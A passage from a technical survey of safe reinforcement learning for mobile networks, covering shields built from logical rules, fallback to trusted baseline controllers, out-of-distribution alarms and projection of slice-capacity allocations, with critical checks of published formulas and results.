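A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. Several common algorithms can, including versions of the deep Q-learning used for tilt control. A post-posed shield works with any agent, even one with a fixed policy, so it would suit an operator that buys a trained agent and cannot alter it.

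When the shield overwrites an action during training, the reward could be credited to either the agent's proposal or the replacement. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe penalising the rejected proposal or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Under either scheme, the agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place.

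When a shield blocks an action, it has to choose the replacement from the list of safe actions for the current state. If the agent ranks its actions by preference, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a software tool for building shields, suggests a fixed safe action instead, such as braking or doing nothing. In the tilt example, however, doing nothing is unsafe at 9° under low load because the load may rise before the next step.

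### Ericsson's shield for antenna tilt

Alshiekh and colleagues assumed that engineers already had a model. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, objected that such a model is hard to obtain for a mobile network, and estimated one from an agent's experience. Their system at Ericsson worked as follows:

1. An agent trained in a simulator, and the system logged each state, action, reward and next state.
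2. The system kept only the quantities that the chosen rule mentions. A full state held between 15 and 45 KPI values.
3. It sorted each remaining quantity into bins, which turned continuous measurements into a finite list of states.
4. It built a reduced MDP from the logged transitions and labelled each state with terms such as "coverage high".
5. It translated the opposite of the rule into an automaton and combined this with the MDP. A search through the result, known as model checking, found the traces that violate the rule.
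6. While the agent ran, the shield blocked an action if the chance of its leading to a violating trace reached 10%.

The reduction in step 2 makes the search practical. With ten bins per quantity, three quantities give 1,000 states, while 15 would give $10^{15}$. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best methods can handle billions of states. That is far too few to cover every combination of tilts in a 21-cell network, but each cell in Ericsson's system chose its tilt independently.

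The simulated city had 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. For a rule about signal, quality and coverage, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6%. Cumulative reward rose by 68.5%, from 24,704 to 41,622.5. Nikou and colleagues also report that unsafe states fell from 994 to 639, but do not make clear which rule this applies to. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou and Orlić, 2021), a shorter account, gives the same two counts without naming the rule. If the counts and percentages came from the same experiment, the run without the shield would have had about 4,100 states and the run with it about 3,500, a difference that neither account explains.

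The reward figures are also hard to interpret. Nikou and colleagues print the reward formula given earlier for tilt control, which has a maximum of zero and so cannot produce the positive totals they report. They must have used a different formula or scale, and a percentage gain depends on where the scale's zero is. Even so, blocking actions did not reduce the agent's reward in this simulation, perhaps because the shield kept it away from states with poor coverage and quality.

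### Why unsafe states remained

Nearly one state in five was still unsafe with the shield on, partly because of the 10% threshold. The shield would allow ten actions that each had an independent 9% chance of causing a breach, but the chance of at least one breach would be 61%. Nikou and colleagues note that a lower threshold would make the shield more conservative.

Könighofer and colleagues show that this problem affects probabilistic shields generally. In their example, a risky action has a 10% chance of causing harm, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. A common type of shield allows any action after which the agent could still keep its remaining risk within the limit. An agent under such a shield can take the risky action at every step, which raises the total risk to 34%.

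Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that once a rule tolerates some risk, no shield can both guarantee that risk stays within the limit in every model and leave every acceptable policy alone. This holds even for a shield that keeps an account of the risk already taken. Suppose the limit is 50%, and the system moves to state A or state B with equal probability. In each state, the agent can take a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm. A policy that chooses the harmful action only in A has a risk of 50%, which is acceptable, while one that chooses it in both states has a risk of 100%. In A, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in B, so allowing the harmful action may mean allowing the second policy, and blocking it may mean interfering with the first.

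The conflict disappears when the tolerated risk is zero, as in the tilt example. Zero tolerance suits hard prohibitions such as the one on cutting off emergency calls, but it can reduce performance because the shield blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to harm. In one of the demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone flew among buildings in gusts of wind. With shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with a zero-risk shield or no shield, although it had more collisions than with the zero-risk shield.

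Errors in Ericsson's estimated model may also have let unsafe actions through. If one bin covered tilts from 8° to 10°, the system would treat them all as the same state, but in the worked example holding the tilt steady is safe at 8° and unsafe at 10°. Leaving out quantities that the rule does not mention may hide a cause of a breach of the rule, and Nikou and colleagues left the resulting loss of accuracy for future work. A model of one cell can miss the effects of its neighbours' tilts.

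Sparse data causes a further error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares shields that use a single estimate of each probability with shields that use a confidence interval and assume the worst value in it. Suppose an agent has tried an action 20 times in some state without a breach. The single estimate of the risk is zero, but the upper end of a 95% interval is about 17%. It takes 36 trials without a breach to bring the upper end below 10%, and more if the guarantee has to cover every transition in the model at once.

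In tests on a media-streaming task and two games, shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields based on intervals met it, but they reduced the reward, and with very few samples the software could not build them at all. The researchers could use a simulator to sample every action in every state, but logs from a trained agent contain few examples of the actions it avoids, so a shield built from them has the least evidence about those actions.

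### When the formula and the English disagree

A perfect network model doesn't help if the logical formula doesn't mean what the engineer intended. Nikou and colleagues give three example rules as formulas with English versions, and none of the formulas matches its English version. In these rules, SINR is the strength of the wanted signal compared with interference and noise, and overshooting (osHigh) means that a cell's signal reaches too far into its neighbours.

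| Printed formula | English version | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}(\neg\text{sinrLow} \wedge \text{quaHigh} \wedge \text{covHigh})$ | SINR, coverage and quality never degrade together | All three are good at every moment |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\text{covHigh} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{quaHigh} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\neg\text{osHigh}$ | The antenna never overshoots, and eventually achieves high coverage and quality | Each of the three happens at least once, including a moment without overshooting |
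| $\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{F}\,\text{covHigh}) \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{quaHigh}$ | High coverage and high quality over all futures | Coverage keeps returning to a high level, but quality has to be high only once |

The first formula is too strict. Each of the three measures can be good or bad, which makes eight combinations. The English version forbids only the one in which all three are bad, whereas the formula forbids seven. To match the English, the formula should be

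$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\text{sinrLow} \vee \text{quaHigh} \vee \text{covHigh}),$$

with "or" in place of "and". The difference affects how to read the results, since this is the rule behind the rise from 76% to 81.6%. If the software used the printed formula, an unsafe state was one in which at least one measure was poor. If it used the English meaning, all three were poor at once in almost a quarter of the states without the shield, which would be a much worse network.

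The second formula is too weak, because an antenna could overshoot at 99 measurements out of 100 and still satisfy it. A shield built from this formula would let a cell interfere with its neighbours indefinitely, as long as it could still stop later. "Never overshoots" is written $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{osHigh}$, a safety property that a shield can enforce step by step.

In the third formula, a bracket closes too early, so "always" applies only to coverage. The English is also ambiguous, because "over all futures" could mean that coverage and quality are high at every moment or that each keeps returning to a high level. An engineer would have to choose between these meanings before anyone could write the correct formula.

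The labels also need definitions. High coverage is good under the rules, and Nikou and colleagues describe the coverage KPI as how adequately the signal covers an area. But their reward falls as that KPI rises. Aumayr and colleagues had used the same reward with KPIs recorded as risks, where it makes sense. Read literally, the 2021 version rewards the agent for poor coverage, while the shield is meant to keep coverage high.

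Engineers can catch many of these errors by testing a formula on short traces whose correct result they already know. For example, a trace with constant overshooting and a single good measurement should fail the second rule, but it passes. Ericsson's *Demonstrating "Symbolic reinforcement learning for safe RAN control"* presents an interface where users select a rule and see which actions the shield blocks. This may reveal a rule that is too strict, because the shield keeps blocking the agent. A rule that is too weak is harder to spot, because the shield also blocks little when the agent behaves well. The interface offers a ready-made list of rules, so one faulty formula could affect every network whose engineers select it.

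### Rules that leave no allowed action

Suppose an engineer adds a rule to the tilt example: to limit interference, the antenna must point down at least 9° whenever a neighbouring cell is busy. The example already requires 8° or less under high load. If high load and a busy neighbour can occur together at any time, no tilt is certain to satisfy both rules at the next step, and the first round of the calculation removes every state. The engineer is left without a shield, though it is useful to discover the conflict before deployment.

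Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements, if possible. In Ericsson's system, people did this by trial and error until the search found some safe traces. This method does not ensure that they relax the least important rule.

Conflicts can also appear after deployment, when an assumption fails. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because of the risk of explosion. The shield's designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur at once, the shield's behaviour is undefined.

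When their software detects such an event, it pauses the agent, weakens the failed assumption and recomputes the shield. If the rules still conflict, it weakens a rule too, and it lists the changes in a form people can read. In tests on the mine pump and the Atari submarine game, agents with the adaptive shield complied with the logical rules and kept near-optimal rewards. In a network, however, a weakened rule may not be acceptable. An operator would have to mark some rules, such as access to emergency services, as ones the software may never relax. Pausing the agent can also do harm, for example when an antenna is at 9° under low load and needs to move.

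### Shielding with incomplete measurements

So far the shield has had access to the exact state, which is rarely possible in a real network. Suppose the agent has sent a command to tilt up to an antenna at 8°, but no confirmation has arrived, so the tilt may be 7° or 8°. Tilting down is safe from 7° but not from 8°, so the shield has to block any downward tilt until the confirmation arrives.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, turned this reasoning into a general method. A state estimator lists every state the system could be in, given the actions and observations so far. After each step, it updates the list to the states that could follow from those already listed and are consistent with the new observation. The shield allows an action only if the agent could still avoid a breach from every list that might result.

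The method needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. When the rule is only to avoid bad states, the model can include transitions that never happen, though these make the shield more cautious. If the model omits a transition that can happen, the guarantee fails. When the agent must also reach a goal, the model has to contain exactly the transitions that are possible.

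Carr and colleagues tested the method on six small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid without hitting an obstacle or a moving robot. The table gives their results for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the tasks. An agent could break the rules at most once per episode.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
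| Shield on throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents that trained behind a shield came to rely on it, and those that lost it suddenly broke the rules hundreds of times, even after learning. Phasing the shield out taught agents to avoid most violations, which may be enough when a breach is only inconvenient, but a hard prohibition requires keeping the shield on. Giving agents the state estimator alone did not prevent violations, because it tracks the system's possible current states and does not predict future ones.

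A shield also does little to help an agent reach its goal. In one task, a policy that chose randomly among the allowed actions reached the target in 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without the shield. An agent that never changed a safe antenna tilt would satisfy a coverage rule without improving anything, so performance still depends on the reward and the training.

Carr and colleagues computed each shield within minutes, but a mobile network is far larger than a grid puzzle, and the list of possible states grows quickly when many measurements are missing. In a follow-up, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the model into parts and computed a shield for each in parallel, which was faster and preserved the safety properties. The parts have to share information about their states and actions,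 so engineers who split a radio network by cell would need to share this information between neighbouring cells.

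## Falling back on a controller engineers already trust

A shield computed from logical rules needs a model of the network, which engineers often lack. They usually do have a controller that has run the network acceptably for years. They can therefore define safety by comparison: an agent is safe if it performs at least as well as this existing controller, called the baseline. Aumayr and colleagues use this definition for antenna tilt, and their main baseline is a rule-based algorithm already in service. For average performance, the requirement is

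$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b),$$

where $J$ is again the expected return and $\pi_b$ is the baseline's policy.

The baseline's decisions already reflect expert knowledge. An engineer who wrote "if the coverage risk is high, tilt up" doesn't have to state the worst acceptable risk or translate it into temporal logic. However, how the agent compares with the baseline depends on what engineers measure. An agent could match the baseline's average reward despite worse coverage, because the tilt reward lets lower interference make up for it. Engineers therefore still need to check hard prohibitions separately.

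Belter and Głąbowski credit the underlying principle to the Simplex architecture, a design for safety-critical systems in which a simple controller can take over from an advanced one. The difficult part is deciding when the simple controller should take over.

### Comparing proposals for antenna tilt

In the 2020 design by Aumayr and colleagues, agents and baselines each send a proposed tilt step to a shield, and only the shield can move the antenna. The shield then reports which step it carried out, so an agent can learn from the baseline's actions as well as its own. The shield has two versions.

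The predictor shield uses a neural network to estimate a cell's next KPIs from its current KPIs and a proposed step. The shield runs the network on every proposal and carries out the one with the best predicted KPIs.

The k-shield, which makes no prediction, carries out the baseline's proposal with probability $k$ and the agent's with probability $1-k$. At first $k$ is close to 1. Every $w$ episodes, the software compares the average reward over the latest $w$ episodes with the average over the previous $w$, and reduces $k$ by a fixed amount $d$ if the reward has not fallen. After some tuning, the researchers chose $w = 2$ and $d = 0.1$.

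They tested both shields in the 21-cell simulated city described earlier, running each experiment with six random seeds. They looked only at early training, when an agent explores most. Unlike the unrestricted DQN agent, agents behind either shield stayed close to the rule-based baseline from the start. With the predictor shield, the DQN agent slightly outperformed the baseline early on. The shields slowed learning a little. They reported curves of average reward and risk but no count of harmful actions, so a few cells could have lost coverage while the average stayed near the baseline's.

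The k-shield makes such losses likely because it does not check the agent's proposals. It carries out a harmful proposal with probability $1-k$, which is one time in ten at $k = 0.9$. If the random draw is independent for each of 21 cells, the chance that at least one cell follows the agent at any given step is 89%.

The rule for reducing $k$ is also weak. It compares the average of recent rewards with the average of slightly older ones, not with what the baseline alone would have earned. While $k$ is near 1, both averages come mostly from the baseline and differ mainly by chance, so $k$ will fall about half the time however bad the agent is. The formula can't raise $k$ again, so the baseline doesn't regain control if traffic changes after the agent has taken over.

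The predictor shield checks every proposal, but its checks are only as accurate as its predictor. Suppose the baseline proposes holding the tilt, and the predictor correctly estimates the coverage risk at 0.30. The agent proposes a downtilt that would raise the risk to 0.40, but the predictor estimates 0.28, so the shield carries out the downtilt. Choosing the lowest predicted risk favours proposals whose risk is underestimated, and an exploring agent often proposes steps that are rare in past data, where prediction errors are more likely.

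The predictor's task was easy in the main experiments because its training data came from the same simulator the agents used. Aumayr and colleagues also tested a predictor trained on records from a real network, which performed about as well. That is encouraging, although the shield still ran only in simulation.

*FAROS* (2026) describes a similar controller for network slices, in which a learned model predicts one step ahead and scores the available actions. The controller replaces the agent's choice if that choice breaks a constraint, or if another action scores at least 0.015 higher. If no candidate satisfies the constraints, it takes one of two fixed actions, depending on whether it has classed the state as risky. The margin avoids replacements over trivial differences, but it favors the agent's choice in close cases. A more cautious design would keep the baseline's action unless the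 agent's looked clearly better.

### Improving on the baseline from its own records

Engineers can avoid live exploration by training an agent on records of what the baseline did. Some actions will be rare in those records, so the agent's estimates of their value will be unreliable. Vannella and colleagues applied a method that follows the baseline where data are scarce. If an action appears fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in similar recorded states, the new policy must give it the same probability as the baseline does. The policy can move the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated return.

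Suppose that in some state the baseline holds the tilt 70% of the time, tilts up 25% and tilts down 5%, and the records contain only two downtilts. With a threshold of 10, the new policy still tilts down 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, it holds or tilts up, whichever looks better.

The tests used the same kind of simulated city, with 20 runs per experiment. One baseline was a rule-based policy from a real network, and the other was a DQN agent whose training the researchers stopped early. The table shows rewards after training on 100 records. Values closer to zero are better.

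| Policy | Average reward | Average in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.562 | −0.649 |
| Unfinished DQN baseline | −0.327 | −0.448 |
| Policy improved from its records | −0.278 | −0.399 |
| Rule-based baseline | −0.219 | −0.309 |
| Policy improved from its records | −0.151 | −0.224 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 |

The policy trained on the rule-based records closed 87.2% of the gap between that baseline and the best policy found. Vannella and colleagues report this result for a threshold of 10, but they label the table it comes from with a threshold of 100. A threshold of 10 is more likely, because with only 100 records, a threshold of 100 should leave almost every action to the baseline.

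The printed formula for counting similar records adds up the distances between the current state and the recorded ones, so the least familiar states get the highest counts. If the software used that formula, it gave the agent the most freedom in those unfamiliar states. The formula may be a misprint, since a sensible count would give distant records less weight.

The results from the rule-based records also varied greatly with the threshold, especially for the worst-performing cell. Vannella and colleagues suggest this is because the rule-based policy nearly always makes the same choice in a given state, so its records contain few alternatives. A controller this consistent can be a poor source of training data even if it is a good fallback. Records from the more random DQN baseline led to an improved policy at every threshold they tried.

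### Switching before a contract is broken

An agent that learns on a live network needs a rule for giving up control in time. Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *OnSlicing*, designed one for agents that allocate radio, transport and computing capacity to slices. In each 15-minute slot, a slice's cost is the fraction by which it misses its target, so a video slice that needs 30 frames a second and gets 20 has a cost of one third. The contract limits the average cost over a day to 5%. With 96 slots, the day's total must stay below 4.8. The agent keeps control while

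$$\sum_{m=0}^{t} c_m + \mu + \eta\sigma < T\,C_{\max}.$$

The sum is the cost so far, and $\mu$ is the expected further cost if the baseline runs for the rest of the day. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty of that forecast, $\eta$ sets how cautious the system is, and $T\,C_{\max}$ is the limit of 4.8. When the left side reaches the limit, the baseline takes over until the day ends.

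For example, suppose a slice has accumulated a cost of 3.9 by noon, the forecast is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 1. The total is 4.6, so the agent continues. If the next slot adds 0.3 and the forecast stays the same, the total becomes 4.9 and the baseline takes over. The forecast is for the baseline because the system needs to know whether it can still meet the contract. A logical shield makes the same check for its safe set, but here a neural network learns the answer from data.

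Liu and colleagues tested the system with 4G and 5G equipment and three smartphones in a cage that blocked outside signals. The slices carried augmented reality, high-definition video and remote control of devices. The agents first learned to imitate the baseline, then continued learning on the testbed. The table compares versions of the system during that second phase.

| Version | Capacity used | Contract violations |
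|---|---|---|
| Switches on the forecast | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| Switches only after the limit is passed | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| Never switches | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Switches on a forecast with large added errors | 52.91% | 1.03% |

Being able to switch to a baseline controller prevented most contract violations, and the forecast prevented most of the rest. Bad forecasts mainly wasted capacity, because they left the baseline in control much of the time. After learning, the agents used 20.19% of capacity, compared with the baseline's 52.18%, and neither violated a contract.

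The daily average suits a contract that allows refunds but would be a poor rule for emergency calls, because a slice could fail completely for up to 72 minutes a day and still stay within 5%. The agents also usually needed up to 100,000 decisions to finish learning. The testbed compressed each 15-minute slot into five seconds, but at the real pace that many decisions would take almost three years, and the switching rule would have to work throughout.

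### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

In one test the baseline took over the video slice slightly too late, after an abnormal spike in violations. Liu and colleagues explain that forecasts can be wrong in states that are new to the network. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) looks for signals that an agent has entered such a state and should hand back control.

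One study of Pensieve, an RL agent that chooses the quality of each few seconds of streamed video, used a simple fallback rule based on how much video the player has already stored. *Learning in situ* (2019) gives good reason to trust this kind of rule. It reports an experiment on a public streaming website in which more sophisticated methods, including RL, did not outperform such a rule.

Rotman and colleagues compared three alarms:

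- Novelty detection learns which patterns of network speed were common in training. It hands over control after three unfamiliar patterns in a row.
- Value disagreement uses five neural networks that estimate the future reward of the same agent. They differ only in their random starting weights. The software discards the two estimates farthest from the average and measures the spread of the other three. It hands over control when that spread keeps varying too much.
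- Action disagreement applies a similar test to the choices of five separately trained agents.

The researchers used two sets of real mobile measurements, from Norway and Belgium, and four artificial ones. Training on one set and testing on another gave 30 mismatched pairs. To compare the three alarms fairly, they adjusted the thresholds so that all three gave the same performance when training and test conditions matched. In those matched conditions, unprotected Pensieve did best and the simple rule worst, with the protected versions in between, so protection reduced performance somewhat.

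In mismatched conditions, unprotected Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing quality at random. All three alarms raised its average, median and worst scores, but the average with action disagreement was still below that of random choice. Novelty detection gave the highest average and worst-case scores. Value disagreement gave the highest single score, probably because it let Pensieve continue in unfamiliar conditions it could handle.

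Rotman and colleagues suspect that action disagreement did badly because there can be several good policies. One agent may raise the video quality now and another a few seconds later, with equally good results. Such agents choose different actions even in familiar conditions, so the threshold has to be high to avoid constant alarms, but a high threshold lets real problems go undetected. The value networks avoid this source of disagreement because they all evaluate the same agent.

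*Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for video calls that uses value disagreement to decide when to fall back on Google's rule-based algorithm. Ten networks estimate the value of the agent's chosen sending rate, and if the standard deviation of their estimates exceeds 40% of the mean, Google's algorithm sets the rate instead. In about 400 emulated calls, the system's average quality score was 67.6, against 65.9 for Google's algorithm alone. The gain was larger for poor calls, with the 10th percentile rising from 50.6 to 60.0. But the score for delay fell from 61.2 to 43.8, so the system did "at least as well as the baseline" on overall quality but not on delay. Kai and colleagues did not test the agent with the fallback switched off, so the fallback's contribution is unknown.

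Engineers can also reject fragile agents before deployment. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), 16 agents that set Internet sending rates all did well in their training conditions, but 9 failed in unfamiliar ones. The paper's screening method removed all 9.

### False alarms, late alarms and rapid switching

The agent for video calls makes a decision every 60 milliseconds, or 1,000 a minute. If one decision in a thousand set off a false alarm, the system would switch needlessly about once a minute. Requiring three alarms in a row, as Rotman and colleagues did for novelty detection, would make false switches extremely rare if the alarms were independent, but they aren't, because successive checks use overlapping measurements. Waiting for three alarms also delays the switch, and in the streaming experiment each decision covered about four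 seconds of video.

Many alarms are false because unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous, so *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) recommends predicting safety violations directly. Engineers can also base the threshold on the share of critical states they are willing to miss, as *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does for electricity networks. If the operator accepts missing 5%, the software sets the threshold so that the fallback covers the other 95% of critical states in a set of calibration data. This does not limit false alarms, and the percentage may not hold for critical states unlike those in the data.

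A partial response makes a false alarm less disruptive. When the network stops matching its digital twin, the controller in *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), which uses a language model for slow decisions, takes smaller steps and tightens its limits. If the language model fails to respond in time, the controller returns to the last policy that passed its checks.

Late alarms can remove almost all the benefit of a fallback. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, simulated one cell in which conditions change just as a new learned controller takes over. He tested 150 controllers and measured the total shortfall in service, which averaged 47.02 with no correction. Returning to the old controller when a KPI crossed a threshold reduced the average to 20.53, but a delay of five control steps raised it to 46.29. A more gradual method mixes the two controllers' outputs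 and shifts weight back to the old one if the cell becomes unstable. With this method, the shortfall was 7.57 without a delay, 34.97 with a delay of five steps and 44.38 with a delay of 40.

The simulation's steps have no stated duration in a real network, so they can't be used to set a deadline for fallback. Kumar points out that 3GPP's work on learned models includes fallback but sets no time limit for it. He also recommends that each piece of equipment be able to fall back on its own, because coordination with the equipment at the other end of the link may have failed.

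Switching back and forth can be harmful in itself. If a change takes seven seconds to show up in the measurements, a system that makes another decision after three seconds will be using measurements that still reflect the old setting. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) sets a minimum of 8 seconds between changes because the estimated delay around the control loop was about 7 seconds. If the same minimum applied to a fallback, it could delay an urgent return to the baseline. Engineers could instead let the baseline take over at once and make the agent wait before it regains control, which in *OnSlicing* means waiting until the next day.

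### When the baseline is unsafe

A baseline's good record is evidence only for the conditions in which it has operated. Aumayr and colleagues note that a baseline may be safe for only part of a network, and that their shield cannot evaluate a proposed action without a safe baseline. They therefore allow several baselines. In their simulation, a predictor shield with one good and one poor baseline picked the better actions.

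The agent may also hand over the network in a state the baseline would never have reached by itself. In the earlier tilt example, once the antenna was at 10° under low load, no available step was certain to keep coverage acceptable. A baseline that took over there could not guarantee safety, however good its record. The handover has to happen while the baseline can still recover, and engineers need to test the handover from states the agent produces.

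Sometimes no controller can meet the target. When Liu and colleagues ran *OnSlicing* with fixed radio settings, the slices violated their contracts 0.66% of the time on 4G and never on 5G. The 4G link lacked the capacity for peak traffic, and switching controllers could not increase it.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, separate these cases from failures that the agent could have avoided. Their system, ReGuard, searches for realistic network conditions $e$ with a large regret,

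$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e),$$

where $\Pi$ is a set of trusted controllers. If all of them do badly too, the regret is small and the search moves on. Hè and colleagues tested Pensieve and two other agents, and found conditions in which the agents lost 43–64% of the performance that a trusted controller achieved. One of the agents, Sage, sets sending rates. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a conventional controller, because it slowed down too sharply after each loss. Sage's behaviour fits the earlier rule that a sender should not speed up as losses rise, so a check of that rule alone would not have revealed the problem.

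ReGuard then compares the agent's decisions with those of the best trusted controller and derives simple rules, such as "when these measurements are high, send slightly faster". When no rule applies, ReGuard leaves the agent's action unchanged. The first set of rules removed 79–85% of the performance gap in difficult conditions without reducing performance in normal ones. Retraining the agents on difficult conditions often worsened their performance in normal ones.

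Regret does not capture harm that the reward leaves out or that every trusted controller would also cause. For example, an agent that cut off emergency calls could have zero regret if the reward did not count those calls, or if every trusted controller would have cut them off too.

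## Correcting an action to fit the rules

A fallback controller takes over the whole decision, even if only part of the agent's action breaks a rule. When an agent proposes a sensible division of radio capacity that exceeds the total by 2%, trimming the proposal may work better than discarding it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe three ways to keep an agent's actions within the rules:

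- Masking removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices in advance, as a preemptive shield does.
- Projection moves a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one.
- Replacement substitutes a permitted action that need not resemble the proposal, such as a trusted controller's choice or a random one.

Suppose a tilt agent's policy gives "tilt up" a probability of 20%, "hold" 30% and "tilt down" 50%, and a coverage rule forbids tilting down. Masking removes that option and scales the other two up to 40% and 60%. Projection changes every downtilt to the nearest permitted step, "hold", so the antenna tilts up 20% of the time and holds 80%. Replacing each downtilt with a random permitted step gives 45% for tilting up and 55% for holding. All three methods prevent downtilts, but they give the agent different experience to learn from.

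Masking, projection and replacement also need different information. Masking requires software to find every permitted action before each decision, which is easy with three tilt steps and hard with continuous quantities such as slice shares. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and some choices, such as two scheduling methods, may have no sensible distance between them. Replacement needs only one action known to be permitted, so it can work when there is no time to search for more. Each method is only as good as its test of what is permitted, which can be a simple limit or a shield that looks several steps ahead.

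### Slice shares that have to add up

3GPP lets an operator set a minimum and a maximum share of radio resources for each slice. The minimums may total at most 100%, while the maximums may total more. In a draft change to the specification, 3GPP describes the minimum as a quota the network must guarantee.

Suppose an agent proposes capacity shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.25 for three slices. They add up to 1.20, so the software divides each by 1.20 and gets 0.500, 0.292 and 0.208. If the second slice has a guaranteed minimum of 0.30, the correction has broken a guarantee that the agent's proposal met. Raising the second share back to 0.30 makes the total 1.008, which is over capacity again. The software could keep alternating between the two corrections, and the errors would shrink each time, but one of the rules would still be slightly broken after any number of rounds.

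The software can avoid this by looking for the nearest allocation that meets both rules at once. If $a$ is the proposal and $x$ the corrected allocation, the problem is

$$\min_{x \ge 0} \sum_{i=1}^{3} (x_i - a_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \le 1, \quad x_2 \ge 0.30.$$

The solution is 0.525, 0.300 and 0.175. Applying corrections one at a time can also work if no later step can undo an earlier one. The software could first reserve 0.30 for the second slice, then divide the remaining 0.70 in proportion to each slice's unmet demand (0.60, 0.05 and 0.25).

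| Method | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Total | Both rules met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's proposal | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 1.200 | No |
| Rescale | 0.500 | 0.292 | 0.208 | 1.000 | No |
| Rescale, then restore the guarantee | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.208 | 1.008 | No |
| Nearest allocation under both rules | 0.525 | 0.300 | 0.175 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Reserve the guarantee, then divide the rest | 0.467 | 0.339 | 0.194 | 1.000 | Yes |

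The allocations in the last two rows both obey the rules but treat customers differently. The nearest allocation takes the same amount from the first and third slices, which cuts the third slice's request by 30% and the first slice's by 12.5%. If the third slice carries hospital equipment, engineers may need another guarantee or a different measure of distance. The 3GPP limit on minimums excludes guarantees such as 0.50, 0.30 and 0.30, which add up to 1.10, so no allocation could satisfy every rule.

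Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *xTRUCE*, measured how often rescaling breaks a guarantee. They simulated four cells and 20 users, three of whom had a guaranteed data rate, and corrupted some of the proposals from the control applications. Clipping and rescaling the actions kept them within the physical limits on power and capacity, but at least one guaranteed user fell short of that rate in 65–92% of decisions, depending on how corrupted the proposals were. When software solved for the physical limits and the operator's rules together, its actions broke neither. On a physical testbed with four 5G devices, up to 9.4% of the rescaled actions that met the physical limits broke the guarantee, while none of the joint method's actions did.

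Joint correction takes longer and works only if a solution exists. Xia and colleagues left out simulated networks that could not physically deliver the guaranteed rates. On the testbed, a typical calculation took 13.3 milliseconds, but 10.7% of calculations missed the 100-millisecond deadline. When a calculation is late, the system can repeat its previous action if that action passes a check against the current limits. Otherwise, it uses a conservative action that it has calculated separately.

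Checking a capacity limit takes only simple arithmetic, but the delay from a given share has to be predicted. *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (2021) uses a neural network to map proposals to allocations within the total capacity. *SafeSlice* (2025) adds a learned model of delay and moves each proposal to the nearest allocation predicted to be safe. Like the predictor shield for antenna tilt, it therefore depends on accurate predictions.

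### What the agent learns from a corrected action

As with a shield, training can credit the reward to either the action the agent proposed or the corrected action the network carried out, with or without a penalty for the proposal. Krasowski and colleagues add the option of learning from both the penalised proposal and the corrected action.

If training credits the reward to the agent's proposal, with no penalty for needing correction, the agent gets no signal that the software changed its action. Under the nearest-allocation method, proposals of 0.60, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, 0.35, 0.35 both become 0.525, 0.300, 0.175. They earn the same reward, so training does not favor the smaller proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The agent's estimate of an action's value becomes flat in the direction that leads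 back to the permitted actions, so training does not move its proposals that way. In an example based on balancing a simulated drone, the agent learned to propose a forbidden action whose corrected version was worse than the best permitted action. Aliasing can therefore reduce performance even when the correction works as intended.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

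$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a - x \rVert^2.$$

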